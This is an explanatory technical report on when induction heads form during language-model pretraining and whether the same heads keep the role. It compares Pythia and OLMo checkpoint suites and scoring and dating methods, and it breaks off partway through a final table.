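# When Induction Heads Form in Language-Model Pretraining, and Whether the Same Heads Keep the Job

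## What is an induction head, and what can saved checkpoints show?

An induction head is a component of a transformer language model that continues repeated patterns. If token A is followed by token B in a text and A appears again later, the head attends to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to predict B next. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic first described such heads in very small models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then reported that induction heads form in language models of every size with more than one layer, within a short stretch early in training. The paper also argued that these heads may supply most of a model's in-context learning, meaning its use of earlier text to predict later text better. The evidence was causal for small models but mostly correlational for large ones.

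Researchers need checkpoints to find out when induction heads form in a full-scale training run, what determines that timing, and whether the heads that first perform induction still perform it at the end of training. Checkpoints are copies of the model's weights that its developers saved at particular points during training.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. At each position, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The next-token loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8, and one that gives the right token a one-in-four chance has a loss of about 1.4. Training updates the model's weights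 in many small steps, each computed from a batch of text to reduce the loss.

The model keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each position. The vector starts as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer adds its output to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. Later layers take their input from it, so whatever an early layer adds is available to them.

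Each layer contains several attention heads, which are the only components that move information between positions. At position i, a head computes a query qᵢ from the residual stream. At every position j up to and including i, it computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The dot product qᵢ·kⱼ measures how well the query matches the key, and a normalising function turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The head then adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream at position i. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token's position a large weight.

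### The two-head circuit

Olsson and colleagues illustrate induction with the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat …", which naturally continues with "sat on the mat". Suppose each word is one token. Two heads in different layers work together to produce the continuation.

The earlier head, called a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one just before it and copies information about that token forward. The residual stream at "sat" then encodes both the current token, "sat", and the previous token, "cat". Likewise, the stream at "on" encodes both "on" and the preceding "sat".

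The induction head is in a later layer than the previous-token head. At the second "cat", its query encodes the current token, "cat". Its keys encode what the previous-token head wrote, so the query best matches the position of "sat", which is marked "came after cat". The head attends there, and its value carries that token's identity, which raises the probability of "sat". Once "sat" is in the text, the same operation finds the position marked "came after sat" and raises the probability of "on". The model can repeat the rest of the phrase in the same way.

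A single-layer model lacks the intermediate step, so its keys at "sat" contain nothing about the neighbouring "cat". A head could match the second "cat" to the first, but it would only retrieve "cat" again. In practice, the circuit needs two layers, though *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) notes a theoretical exception, a single layer with exponentially wider vectors.

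This procedure does not depend on which tokens A and B are. A model could also learn that "San" often precedes "Francisco", but such a stored statistic doesn't help with pairs that were not in its training data. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Stored statistics can't predict the second copy, so a head that attends to the right token during the second copy and raises that token's probability must be using the first.

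The circuit is easy to locate in real models. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) measured how strongly the output of each earlier head overlaps with what a given induction head matches on. In this report, L5·H2 means head 2 of layer 5, with both numbers counted from zero. In Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, L5·H2 had the strongest overlap of any earlier head for each of three induction heads, L8·H6, L10·H9 and L11·H14. In the older GPT-2 small, L4·H11 also ranked first for L5·H1, L5·H5 and L6·H9. When Li removed the part of L5·H2's attention that distinguishes "one before" from "one after", the loss on repeated sequences rose from 0.52 to 2.24. The textbook pair of heads is therefore a simplification, because one previous-token head can feed several induction heads, some of them many layers later.

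### Behaviour, function and identity

When several heads do similar work, "the model has learned induction" can mean at least three things. It can be a claim about behaviour, that the model continues repeats, which anyone can test from its outputs alone. It can be a claim about function, that at least one head has the induction pattern of attention and copying. Or it can be a claim about identity, that a particular head has that pattern, such as L8·H6 among the 384 heads in Pythia-410M.

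A head's behaviour and its effect on the model's predictions can change at different times. Aoyama and colleagues compared head-level and model-level measures in a 125-million-parameter model they trained themselves. All of the measures changed abruptly at about the same point, but the share of repeats the model predicted correctly rose slightly later than the heads' scores. Part of the reason is that a prediction counts as correct only when the right token ranks first, so that token can rise from 50,257th place to second without increasing the share.

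Outputs and internals should also be assessed separately at early checkpoints because training is still changing the unembedding, the final matrix that converts the residual stream into a score for each vocabulary token. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model's final vector gives "is" a higher score than "are" when decoded with the matrix from that step, but "are" scores higher when the same vector is decoded with the matrix from the end of training. The example concerns grammar, not copying, but copying behaviour that appears late may likewise depend on a mechanism that formed earlier.

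A model can keep performing induction while the heads that do it change. Aoyama and colleagues plot the highest induction score of any head in the model, and such a curve can stay flat throughout training even as the top-scoring head changes repeatedly. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, screened every head separately at each checkpoint of three models and found that the early and final sets of induction heads overlapped by only about a third.

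A head's label can be used for this kind of comparison only within one run, where L8·H6 refers to the same block of weights from the first step to the last. Head numbers don't correspond between runs with different random starting weights, because only those weights distinguish the heads in a layer before training. Layer numbers can still be compared across runs because layers act in a fixed order.

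### The public checkpoint suites

Most of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI built for studying training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Models trained on the same version received the same data in the same order, and the team released tools for reconstructing every batch. The smallest model has 48 attention heads and the largest has 1,440.

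Each model has 154 checkpoints: the untrained model at step 0, ten early saves at steps that double from 1 to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Whatever the model's size, a step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, so 1,000 steps cover about 2.10 billion tokens. Step 512 falls at 1.07 billion tokens, step 2,000 at 4.19 billion and the last step at 299.9 billion. (Xu's list of checkpoints gives half the correct number of tokens for steps 8 and 64, but this doesn't matter because no induction head exists that early.) The deduplicated text has only 207 billion tokens, so models trained on it begin a second pass at around step 99,000.

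One run per size and dataset isn't enough to distinguish typical results from accidental ones. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on the same checkpoint schedule, for about 7,000 new checkpoints. Each run has its own random seed, which here determines the starting weights, the order of the data and how the data is packed into sequences. If different heads become induction heads in two of these runs, we can't tell from the suite which of those changes was responsible. Two of the 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in loss, and van der Wal and colleagues treat them as outliers.

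Pythia's training runs are short by current standards. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) were trained on far more tokens. Xu used OLMo 1B, with checkpoints to about 3 trillion tokens, and OLMoE, a variant that activates only some of its parameters for each token, with checkpoints to about 5 trillion. These long runs are valuable for studying whether heads persist. They reveal little about how heads form, because the earliest public checkpoint in the versions Xu studied comes at 2 billion tokens for OLMo 1B and 20 billion for OLMoE.

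Newer releases have only partly improved on this. Aoyama and colleagues considered Pythia the only family with early enough checkpoints, but He and colleagues used OLMo-2-7B checkpoints from steps that include 150, 600, 700, 850 and 900. At about 4.2 million tokens a step, the last four fall between 2.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, where Pythia has no checkpoints. He and colleagues used them to track the unembedding matrix, not induction. A second release, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, has checkpoints every 1,000 steps for the first 37,000 steps of a smaller model. It is a rerun from the official model's starting weights, and the official run has matching checkpoints only at steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000. Early checkpoints are scarce elsewhere, as the sampling notes in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) show for Olmo 3 and for Apertus, whose first checkpoint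 comes after 210 billion tokens.

| Suite | Tokens per step | Earliest checkpoints after step 0 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M–12B | 2.1 million | steps 1, 2, 4 … 512, then 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens) | Biderman and colleagues |
| PolyPythias, 14M–410M | 2.1 million | as Pythia, with ten seeds per size | van der Wal and colleagues |
| OLMo-2-7B | about 4.2 million | step 150 (0.6 billion), then 600 (2.5 billion) | He and colleagues |
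| OLMo 1B | 2.1 million | step 1,000 (2 billion) | Xu |
| OLMo 2 1B, early rerun | 2.1 million | step 1,000 (2.1 billion) | Ai2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | about 4.2 million | step 1,000 (4.2 billion) | *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* |
| TinyLlama | about 2 million | step 5,000 (10 billion) | He and colleagues |
| OLMoE | about 4.2 million | step 5,000 (20 billion) | Xu |
| SmolLM3 | about 2.4 million | step 40,000 (94 billion) | He and colleagues |

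Step numbers are not comparable across these suites. By step 1,000, OLMo-2-7B has trained on twice as much text as Pythia has. Token counts are better but still imperfect for comparison, because batch size and sequence length also affect when induction heads form.

### The gap between steps 512 and 2,000

Even Pythia has few checkpoints from the period when induction heads form. After step 512, the next checkpoints are at step 1,000, about a billion tokens later, and step 2,000, another 2.1 billion tokens later. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) reports that the induction score in the deduplicated Pythia-410M rises from 0.03 at step 512 to 0.88 at step 1,000, so nearly the whole transition falls between two consecutive checkpoints. Li's measurements show that the previous-token head has already partly formed by step 512, with its score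 rising from 0.37 to 0.95 over the same interval in both Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

Saved checkpoints can only place a change between two bounds. Pythia-410M, for example, acquired strong induction heads between 1.07 and 2.10 billion tokens, but its checkpoints don't show whether this took 50 steps or 400, or which of two changes within that interval came first. Olsson and colleagues gave a window of roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens for their own models, and only one Pythia checkpoint, step 2,000, falls within it. Studies that use only some of the checkpoints have wider gaps. Xu's selection for Pythia-1B skips from step 512 to step 3,000, or from 1.1 to 6.3 billion tokens.

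Some researchers have responded by retraining small Pythia models. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses a retrained 14-million-parameter model, saved every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses new runs of the 14M, 31M, 70M and 160M models, saved frequently while the heads of interest form. Such reruns can show closely when the transition happens in small models. They are weaker evidence of which heads took part in the original run, because a new run may form its induction heads in different places. Ai2 warns that even its rerun, which began from the official model's exact starting weights, is not identical to the original.

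## How are induction heads detected and dated at a checkpoint?

Researchers can run any saved checkpoint like a finished model, so they date induction heads by giving every checkpoint the same test and looking for the point where the results change. Some tests measure where a single head attends, others measure what that head adds to the output, and others measure what the whole model predicts. These measurements don't all change at the same point in training, so a date means little unless the test is named.

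### Scoring a single head

The most common test is the prefix-matching score, which Olsson and colleagues used to find induction heads in their models. The researcher feeds the model n random tokens followed by the same n tokens again. At each position i in the second copy, the token that induction should pick out is at position i − n + 1, just after the earlier occurrence of the current token. The score is the average attention the head gives to those positions:

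PS = (1/n) × Σ α(i, i − n + 1), summed from i = n + 1 to i = 2n

Here α(i, j) is the head's attention weight from position i to position j. In the example sequence "fox lamp tin rug fox lamp tin rug", each word is one token, so n = 4. The weights below are invented.

| Position i | Current token | Target position | Target token | Attention to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | fox | 2 | lamp | 0.90 |
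| 6 | lamp | 3 | tin | 0.80 |
| 7 | tin | 4 | rug | 0.85 |
| 8 | rug | 5 | fox | 0.65 |

The average is 0.80, so this is a strong induction head. A duplicate-token head would score close to zero because it attends from the second "fox" to the first "fox", which is one position too early.

A head that spread its attention evenly would score 0.16 on this short sequence, since it can attend to only five to eight positions. With 50 repeated tokens, the same head would score about 0.014. Fifty is the default in TransformerLens, a software library for analyzing language models, and Aoyama and colleagues use it wherever the model's context is long enough. For models with very short contexts, they simulated random attention to find how high a head could score by chance. At the 1% significance level, a head had to score above 0.72 with a context of 4 tokens, 0.35 with 8 and 0.16 with 16. None of their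 models with contexts that short exceeded these thresholds, although the raw scores looked reasonably high.

An induction head must also make the model more likely to predict the token it attends to, and logit attribution measures this effect. A logit is the raw score the model gives a vocabulary entry before converting the scores to probabilities. Researchers multiply the head's output by the head's output matrix and then by the unembedding, which gives the amount the head adds to each token's logit. They then centre these amounts over the tokens in the test sequence and compare the positive contribution to the correct token with the contributions to the rest.

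Logit attribution measures only a head's direct effect on the output, excluding any effect through later layers. The calculation also uses the unembedding of the checkpoint under test, which is still changing early in training. Aoyama and colleagues found the two head-level scores so highly correlated that they report mainly prefix matching. Olsson and colleagues likewise found that heads in their own models with a positive prefix-matching score were more likely to have a positive copying score, especially among the top scorers.

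Even so, a small detail of the test can cause it to miss a head. Olsson and colleagues note that they accidentally left the start-of-sequence token out of their copying test, and that without it some heads that matched prefixes on real text got anomalously low scores on test sequences.

### Scoring the whole model

Associative-recall accuracy measures the whole model's predictions on the same repeated random sequence, not the behavior of individual heads. It is the share of tokens in the second copy that the model ranks as the most likely next token. Mean rank is the average rank the model gives the correct token in the second copy, so a perfect score is 1.

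Suppose the model ranks the four tokens of the second copy 20,000th, 1st, 1st and 2nd. Its accuracy is 0.5 and its mean rank is about 5,001. The first rank is so poor because nothing in the first copy indicates that "fox" will come after "rug", yet the formula Aoyama and colleagues give includes this token. With 50 tokens in the second copy, a model that copied perfectly would therefore reach an accuracy of about 0.98, and that one token could add several hundred to its mean rank.

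Accuracy rises later than the attention score because a prediction counts as correct only when the correct token ranks first. If a common word starts with a logit 6 points above that of the correct token, and an induction head adds 10 points times its attention weight to the correct token, then at a weight of 0.5 the head adds 5 points. The correct token may now outrank thousands of others, but the common word still ranks first, so accuracy is still zero. At a weight of 0.7 the head adds 7 points and the correct token ranks first. Most of the rise in the attention score therefore happens before accuracy changes at all. Mean rank improves as the correct token passes other tokens, so it changes earlier than accuracy does. A head may also learn where to attend before it has fully learned to copy, which would delay accuracy further.

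Accuracy can stay low even at the end of training. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested fully trained models on sequences in which a pair A B appears once among random tokens and A appears again at the end. Pythia-1B predicted B only 4.05% of the time and OLMo 1B only 1.00%, although both have heads that attend strongly to B. A single pair is presumably much weaker evidence of a repeat than a long run of matching tokens. A researcher who dated induction by the step when accuracy on this test passed 50% would conclude that neither model ever learned it.

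The in-context learning score is measured on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues define it as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A model with a loss of 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500 has a score of −0.4, and it typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. A more negative score means that the model gains more from the extra context.

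This score responds to anything that helps the model use earlier text, including knowledge of the topic or the author's style, so it can't by itself identify induction. It is also a difference between two quantities that both change during training. Olsson and colleagues point out that the loss at token 50 keeps falling, so a constant score doesn't show that the mechanisms behind it have stayed the same.

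The name is also confusing, because many researchers use "in-context learning" for the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that the loss measure and few-shot performance depend on different heads. They renamed the loss measure "token-loss difference" and reversed its sign, so higher is better in their graphs.

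### Xu's selectivity screen

Later in training, many heads put most of their attention on the first token of any text, and a head can have more than one role. Xu's study of Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE therefore identifies induction heads by a ratio, measured on 2,000 synthetic sequences of 256 tokens, each with the form filler, A, B, filler, A. The ratio is the head's attention from the final A to B, divided by a baseline for other positions. A head counts as an induction head if its ratio is at least 50.

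The baseline in Xu's induction ratio is probably the head's actual average attention to the other positions, although Xu's formula gives it as uniform attention, 1/(T − k), where T is the number of tokens and k the number of targets. With T = 256 and k = 1, uniform attention is 1/255, so no ratio could exceed 255, but Xu reports a ratio of 681 for one head in a GPT-2-style model. Xu also had to run early Pythia-1B checkpoints at higher numerical precision because the baseline attention was too small for 16-bit numbers, which can represent 1/255. With either baseline, the 50-fold threshold is less demanding than it sounds, since a head reaches it with between 16% and 20% of its attention on B.

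The number 50 came from an experiment on the finished Pythia-410M. Removing the 8 heads with ratios of at least 100 cut accuracy on the synthetic test from 3.7% to 0.10%, and removing all 11 heads with ratios of at least 50 cut it to zero. Xu carried the threshold over to the larger models and checked it there afterwards. It suited OLMoE, where thresholds of 30 and 50 select the same four heads. In OLMo 1B, two heads with ratios above 100 already accounted for nearly the whole effect. Pythia-1B has no such clean break:

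| Threshold in Pythia-1B | Heads selected | Accuracy after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| none removed | 0 | 4.05% |
| 50 | 3 | 0.25% |
| 30 | 6 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 11 | 0% |

The number of induction heads in Pythia-1B could be 3, 6 or 11, depending on how much of the effect they must account for. The accuracy figures are also fragile. When Xu removed random heads from the same layers as the 11, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 36.05% across nine draws. With a baseline this low, a single random comparison is a poor control.

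To measure how high the ratio goes by chance, Xu also ran a null test that replaces B with a randomly chosen position outside the pattern and computes the same ratio. The test used 500 random draws at each of five Pythia-1B checkpoints.

| Step | 99th percentile of null | Highest null ratio | Highest real ratio | Heads above the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.47 | 7.33 | 125.47 | 20 |
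| 5,000 | 1.86 | 256.15 | 177.59 | 33 |
| 20,000 | 2.08 | 74.16 | 192.35 | 33 |
| 80,000 | 1.45 | 767.51 | 152.02 | 43 |
| 143,000 | 1.98 | 482.27 | 181.60 | 33 |

The 99th percentile of the background hardly changes during training. If it drifted, heads could seem to gain or lose induction-head status when only the background had changed. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, at least in Pythia-1B from step 1,000 onwards.

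The highest null ratio, by contrast, varies a hundredfold and exceeds 50 at four of the five checkpoints. Xu attributes this to heads that concentrate their attention on one place, which the random draw occasionally lands on. A ratio above 50 is therefore strong evidence, but it can arise by chance and is worth confirming by removing the head.

The last column includes many heads that attend only slightly more than expected to the induction target. Chance alone would put about one of Pythia-1B's 128 heads above the 99th percentile. The actual number is between 20 and 43, but only three heads pass the 50-fold threshold at the end of training. Xu suggests a ratio of 2 as a first filter, followed by closer tests. In the five models checked, this filter kept every head with a ratio of at least 10 and removed roughly 60% to 80% of all heads.

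### Turning a curve into a date

After scoring every checkpoint, a researcher needs a rule for choosing one emergence point on the curve. Aoyama and colleagues describe three. One picks the first checkpoint where the score exceeds a chosen threshold, and another picks the steepest part of the curve. The third, which they use, fits three connected straight lines to the flat start, the rise and the plateau, and picks the first knot, where the first two lines meet.

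Here is an invented curve, with a checkpoint every 200 steps:

| Step | 0–600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,600–2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-matching score | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the first crossing is at step 1,200. The steepest rise is between steps 1,200 and 1,400, so that rule gives step 1,300 if we take the midpoint. The best-fitting middle line climbs 0.09 every 100 steps and meets the flat start at about step 710. At Pythia's batch size, these dates correspond to 2.5, 2.7 and 1.5 billion tokens, so the emergence dates for a single run differ by almost a factor of two depending on the rule.

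The knot marks the onset of the rise and doesn't depend on an arbitrary threshold, but does require the curve to have roughly the assumed shape. The steepest slope marks the middle of the transition. A threshold is the simplest rule to apply to a single head, but lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 moves the date in this example from step 1,200 to step 1,000.

None of the rules can recover what happened between checkpoints. Suppose the only checkpoints saved during the rise were at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, as in Pythia, and their scores were 0, 0.25 and 0.80. The threshold rule now gives step 2,000. The three-line fit passes exactly through all the points for any first knot from about step 545 up to nearly 1,000. Fitting software will still return a single step, but the data don't favor it over any other in that range. This matters for the work of Aoyama and colleagues because six of the 35 models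 to which they applied the rule are Pythia models. They saved checkpoints of their own runs every million tokens at first, but only every 100 million after the first 100 million.

Xu's dates show the same effect. Xu counts a head as formed at the first sampled checkpoint where it passes the threshold, so no head in the main Pythia-1B set could be dated between steps 512 and 3,000. But the null test included step 1,000, where the highest real ratio was already 125.

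Olsson and colleagues dated the formation of induction heads to a window of training rather than a single point. They chose the window from the rate of change of the in-context learning score. Because they did not use induction scores to choose it, the rise in those scores within the window is more informative. For the large models, though, they had only 14 or 15 snapshots from the whole of training, and they acknowledge that coincidence in time is weaker evidence at that resolution.

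### Which heads to follow

To measure turnover, the researcher has to decide which heads to follow, and some choices make it impossible to see. Consider a model in which only three heads ever perform induction, again with invented scores:

| Head | Score at formation | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| R | 0.1 | 0.8 |

One method is to identify the induction heads in the finished model and trace them back through earlier checkpoints. This selects P and R, and shows that P was an induction head from the start and that R became one later. Q is missing from the graph because it was no longer an induction head by the end of training. Since the method leaves out all such heads, every head in the graph seems to acquire induction and keep it.

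Another method is to select the highest-scoring heads anew at each checkpoint and average their scores. Yin and Steinhardt do this with the top 2% of heads in seven Pythia models, at eight checkpoints each. In the example, the average of the top two is 0.85 at both times, so the curve is flat even though one of the two heads is different. The method is good for tracking the strength of induction in the model over time, but it always selects the same number of heads, even at checkpoints where no head performs induction.

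The third method screens every head at each checkpoint and records which ones pass. With a threshold of 0.5, P and Q pass at formation, and P and R pass at the end. One head is in both lists and three are in at least one, so the Jaccard overlap is 1/3. Of the three methods, only this one would show that Q had dropped out. Xu uses it to measure turnover, and defines the formation set as all heads that pass at the first checkpoint where any head does.

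Yin and Steinhardt partly overcame backward tracing's failure to find former induction heads. Besides averages, they traced individual heads, including those that scored highest as function-vector heads, which encode the task shown by the examples in a prompt. Many of these had high induction scores earlier in training. Choosing heads by their later function can therefore reveal former induction heads, but only those that took on a function the researcher tested for.

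Fresh screening can also exaggerate turnover. A head whose ratio falls from 52 to 48 drops off Xu's list although it has barely changed, and with lists this short, one head makes a large difference. Two lists of three heads have an overlap of 0.5 if they differ by one head and 0.2 if they differ by two. Repeating the comparison at several thresholds, as Xu does, helps to separate heads that lose the pattern from those whose ratios stay close to the cutoff.

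Detection also depends on how a screen handles heads with two roles. Xu's test can assign each head to the class in which its ratio is highest, if that ratio exceeds 30, or it can list every head that passes the induction threshold, regardless of its other roles. In Pythia-410M, L11·H14 has a ratio of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction. The first approach labels it an attention sink, yet removing it alone halves the model's accuracy on the induction test. If an induction head acquired a second role like this late in training, classifying it by its highest ratio would wrongly show that it had stopped doing induction. Xu therefore uses the full list for induction, though this list still omits heads that support induction without showing the induction attention pattern.

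## When do induction heads appear in full-scale pretraining runs?

In Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, the full-scale models with the most precise dates, strong induction heads appear between about 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, within the first 1% of training. Published dates for full-scale runs range more widely, from 1 billion to 23 billion tokens. Most of this variation comes from gaps between checkpoints and from different criteria for saying that induction heads have appeared.

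Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) dated the appearance of induction heads in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They used Pythia's full set of checkpoints, but scored only the heads that mattered for particular tasks. The table lists their date with those from the studies already introduced.

| Study | Models | What it measured | Checkpoints around formation (billions of tokens) | Date (tokens) | Share of training |
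|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Six models, 13M–13B | In-context learning score and prefix matching | 1.07, 2.15, then about 4.3 or later | 2.5–5 billion | About 1–2% in large models |
| Tigges and colleagues | Pythia, 70M–2.8B | Summed induction scores of heads used in tasks | 1.07, 2.10, 4.19 | Soon after 2 billion | 0.7% |
| Yin and Steinhardt | Pythia, 70M–6.9B | Mean induction score of the top 2% of heads | Eight in the whole run | About 2.1 billion | 0.7% |
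| Li | Pythia-160M and 410M | Previous-token and induction behaviour | 1.07, 2.10, 4.19 | 1–4 billion | 0.4–1.4% |
| Xu, main screen | Pythia-1B | Heads with an induction ratio of at least 50 | 1.07, 6.29 | About 6 billion | 2% |
| Xu, null test | Pythia-1B | Highest induction ratio of any head | 2.10, 10.5 | By 2.1 billion | 0.7% |
| Xu, main screen | OLMo 1B | Heads with an induction ratio of at least 50 | 2, 10, 23 | First head by 2 or 10 billion, three by 23 billion | 0.07–0.8% |
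| Xu, main screen | OLMoE | Heads with an induction ratio of at least 50 | 20, 41 | By 20 billion | 0.4% |

### The Pythia dates

The date of 6 billion tokens for Pythia-1B is only an upper bound, because Xu's main screen found no head above the threshold at step 512 (1.07 billion tokens) and did not check again until step 3,000. The null test found one head with a ratio of 125 at step 1,000 (2.10 billion tokens), far above anything chance produced at that step, so the first crossing must lie between 1.07 and 2.10 billion tokens.

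The paper doesn't identify the head with the ratio of 125, so it may not be one of the three induction heads in the finished model. Xu writes that more closely spaced checkpoints between steps 512 and 3,000 are needed to settle the order of events in Pythia-1B. The checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000 are already public, and screening every head at both would show which heads formed first.

A table in the same paper conflicts with this account, putting the first of Pythia-1B's three final heads at 0.5 billion tokens. This is probably a mistake, because the model's strongest final head, L4·H4, had a ratio of only 0.2 at that point, and the paper elsewhere gives 6 billion tokens as the first checkpoint where any head passes. Li also found no sign of induction up to 0.5 billion tokens in Pythia-160M or Pythia-410M.

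L4·H4 does show that the rise begins before a head crosses the threshold:

| Tokens (billions) | Induction ratio of L4·H4 |
|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 3.9 |
| 6.29 | 171.8 |
| 20.97 | 150.7 |
| 79.69 | 147.9 |
| 299.89 | 181.6 |

A ratio of 3.9 is far below 50 but well above the background level measured in the null test at later checkpoints, so the head had probably begun to form by step 512. Aoyama and colleagues date the start of the rise, so their rule should give earlier dates than a threshold does. Their equation, which the next section explains, puts the start at about 0.8 billion tokens for Pythia's training settings, which is compatible with a strong head by 2.1 billion.

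Li's range of 1 to 4 billion tokens also depends on the checkpoint spacing. It runs from step 512 to step 2,000, with only the step 1,000 checkpoint in between. Checkpoints in this stretch of Pythia's training are about a full doubling apart, not half a doubling as Li describes. Within the range, the previous-token score jumps first, followed by induction behaviour, the model's advantage on the second copy of a repeated sequence, and the connection between the two kinds of head.

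The timing is known more precisely for Pythia-410M. In the deduplicated version, nearly all of the increase in induction score happened between steps 512 and 1,000, so the later part of Li's range covers only the rest of the increase.

Tigges and colleagues dated the appearance of induction heads less directly, to "soon after" 2 billion tokens. They gave the models tasks such as choosing the right name in a sentence about two people and completing a range of years with a later year. At each checkpoint, they estimated how much each connection between model components contributed to a task. They then searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, and added up the induction scores of the attention heads in that set.

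This method could easily date induction too late, because it ignores any induction head that the task doesn't use, and the sets it finds before a model can do the task are generally not meaningful. Even so, its result is about as early as the checkpoints allow for anything that forms after step 512, since the next checkpoint is at 2.10 billion tokens. Yin and Steinhardt also placed the rise at around step 1,000 in all seven of their models. The figure of two billion tokens partly reflects when induction forms in Pythia and partly which checkpoints are available.

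The same limitation applies to comparisons between model sizes. If a 70-million-parameter model formed its induction heads at 1.2 billion tokens and a 6.9-billion-parameter model did so at 2.0 billion, both would first show them at the step-1,000 checkpoint. The Pythia results therefore rule out large differences in timing between sizes, but not a nearly twofold difference.

### Why Anthropic's models have a later date

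Olsson and colleagues give a later window, 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, but their section on model details puts the change at approximately 1 to 3 billion tokens for a series of small models with one to six layers. The one-layer models belong to that series, yet a one-layer model is also among the three plotted to introduce the later window. The two ranges overlap only between 2.5 and 3 billion tokens.

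The second range comes from more closely spaced snapshots. The team saved the small models every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens, for 200 snapshots each. For the six full-scale models, the gap between snapshots doubled each time, with one at 1.07 billion tokens and the next at 2.15 billion. In the four models with up to 810 million parameters, the following snapshot came at about 4.3 billion tokens. It came later in the 2.7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models because the team increased the tokens per step.

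At most one full-scale snapshot can fall between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. If a head were absent at 2.15 billion tokens and strong at 4.3 billion, it could have formed at any point in between. The full-scale data are consistent with heads forming in the 2.5-to-5-billion-token window, but they can't establish when that window starts or ends.

The window also spans the improvement in the in-context learning score, from a gain of less than 0.15 to one of about 0.4, and ends when that improvement levels off. A threshold date marks only when the first head becomes strong, which should happen earlier.

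These differences in method may not account for the whole gap between Pythia and Anthropic's models, because batch size and sequence length also affect when induction heads form. Up to the snapshot at 2.15 billion tokens, the full-scale Anthropic models processed about 1.05 million tokens per step in sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, whereas Pythia processed 2.1 million per step in sequences of 2,048.

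### The OLMo dates

In the discussion, Xu puts induction at about 20 billion tokens in the two OLMo models and 6 billion in Pythia-1B. The checkpoints don't support reading these figures as formation dates and concluding that induction forms more than three times later on the OLMo models' training data.

OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens. At least five heads already pass the threshold there, so they must have begun forming earlier, but we can't tell from the public data how much earlier.

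The paper is inconsistent about whether OLMo 1B shows induction at its 2-billion-token checkpoint. According to the text, induction appears at about 10 billion tokens, but the table of final heads lists one of the model's three heads at 2 billion and a second by 10 billion. The abstract's figure of 23 billion is the first checkpoint where at least three heads pass.

Another result in the paper suggests that the first head appears by 2 billion tokens. Xu compares the heads that pass at the first successful checkpoint with the three that pass at the end. The overlap is one-third, and none of the early heads drops out, so exactly one head must pass at the early checkpoint. Two of the final heads already pass at 10 billion tokens, so the first successful checkpoint must be the one at 2 billion.

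This reasoning depends on the same table that probably has the wrong date for Pythia-1B, so the OLMo 1B entry needs checking against the raw scores. If the entry is correct, OLMo 1B already had an induction head at its first public checkpoint, and that head could have formed at the same time as those in Pythia. If the entry is wrong, the first head still formed by about 10 billion tokens.

The OLMo dates are imprecise, but they are precise enough to support one of Xu's main conclusions, that induction heads form well before most attention sinks (heads that attend mainly to the first token). Sinks first make up half of all heads at the 264-billion-token checkpoint in OLMo 1B and the 419-billion-token checkpoint in OLMoE. By Xu's calculation, these token counts are 11.5 and 21 times those at which induction heads form.

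The sink dates are also upper bounds, so the gaps could be smaller than Xu's figures. But sinks still made up only 7% of OLMo 1B's heads at 117 billion tokens, and 42% of OLMoE's at 104 billion. Even with the latest possible dates for induction, the gap is at least fivefold in both models.

### From the first head to the full set

The first strong head appears well before the model has its final set of induction heads. To measure this delay, Xu took the heads that pass the 50-fold threshold in each finished model and counted how many already passed it at earlier checkpoints.

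| Model | Final induction heads | Two-thirds found by | Share of training | All found by | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 3 | 6 billion tokens | 2% | 80 billion | 27% |
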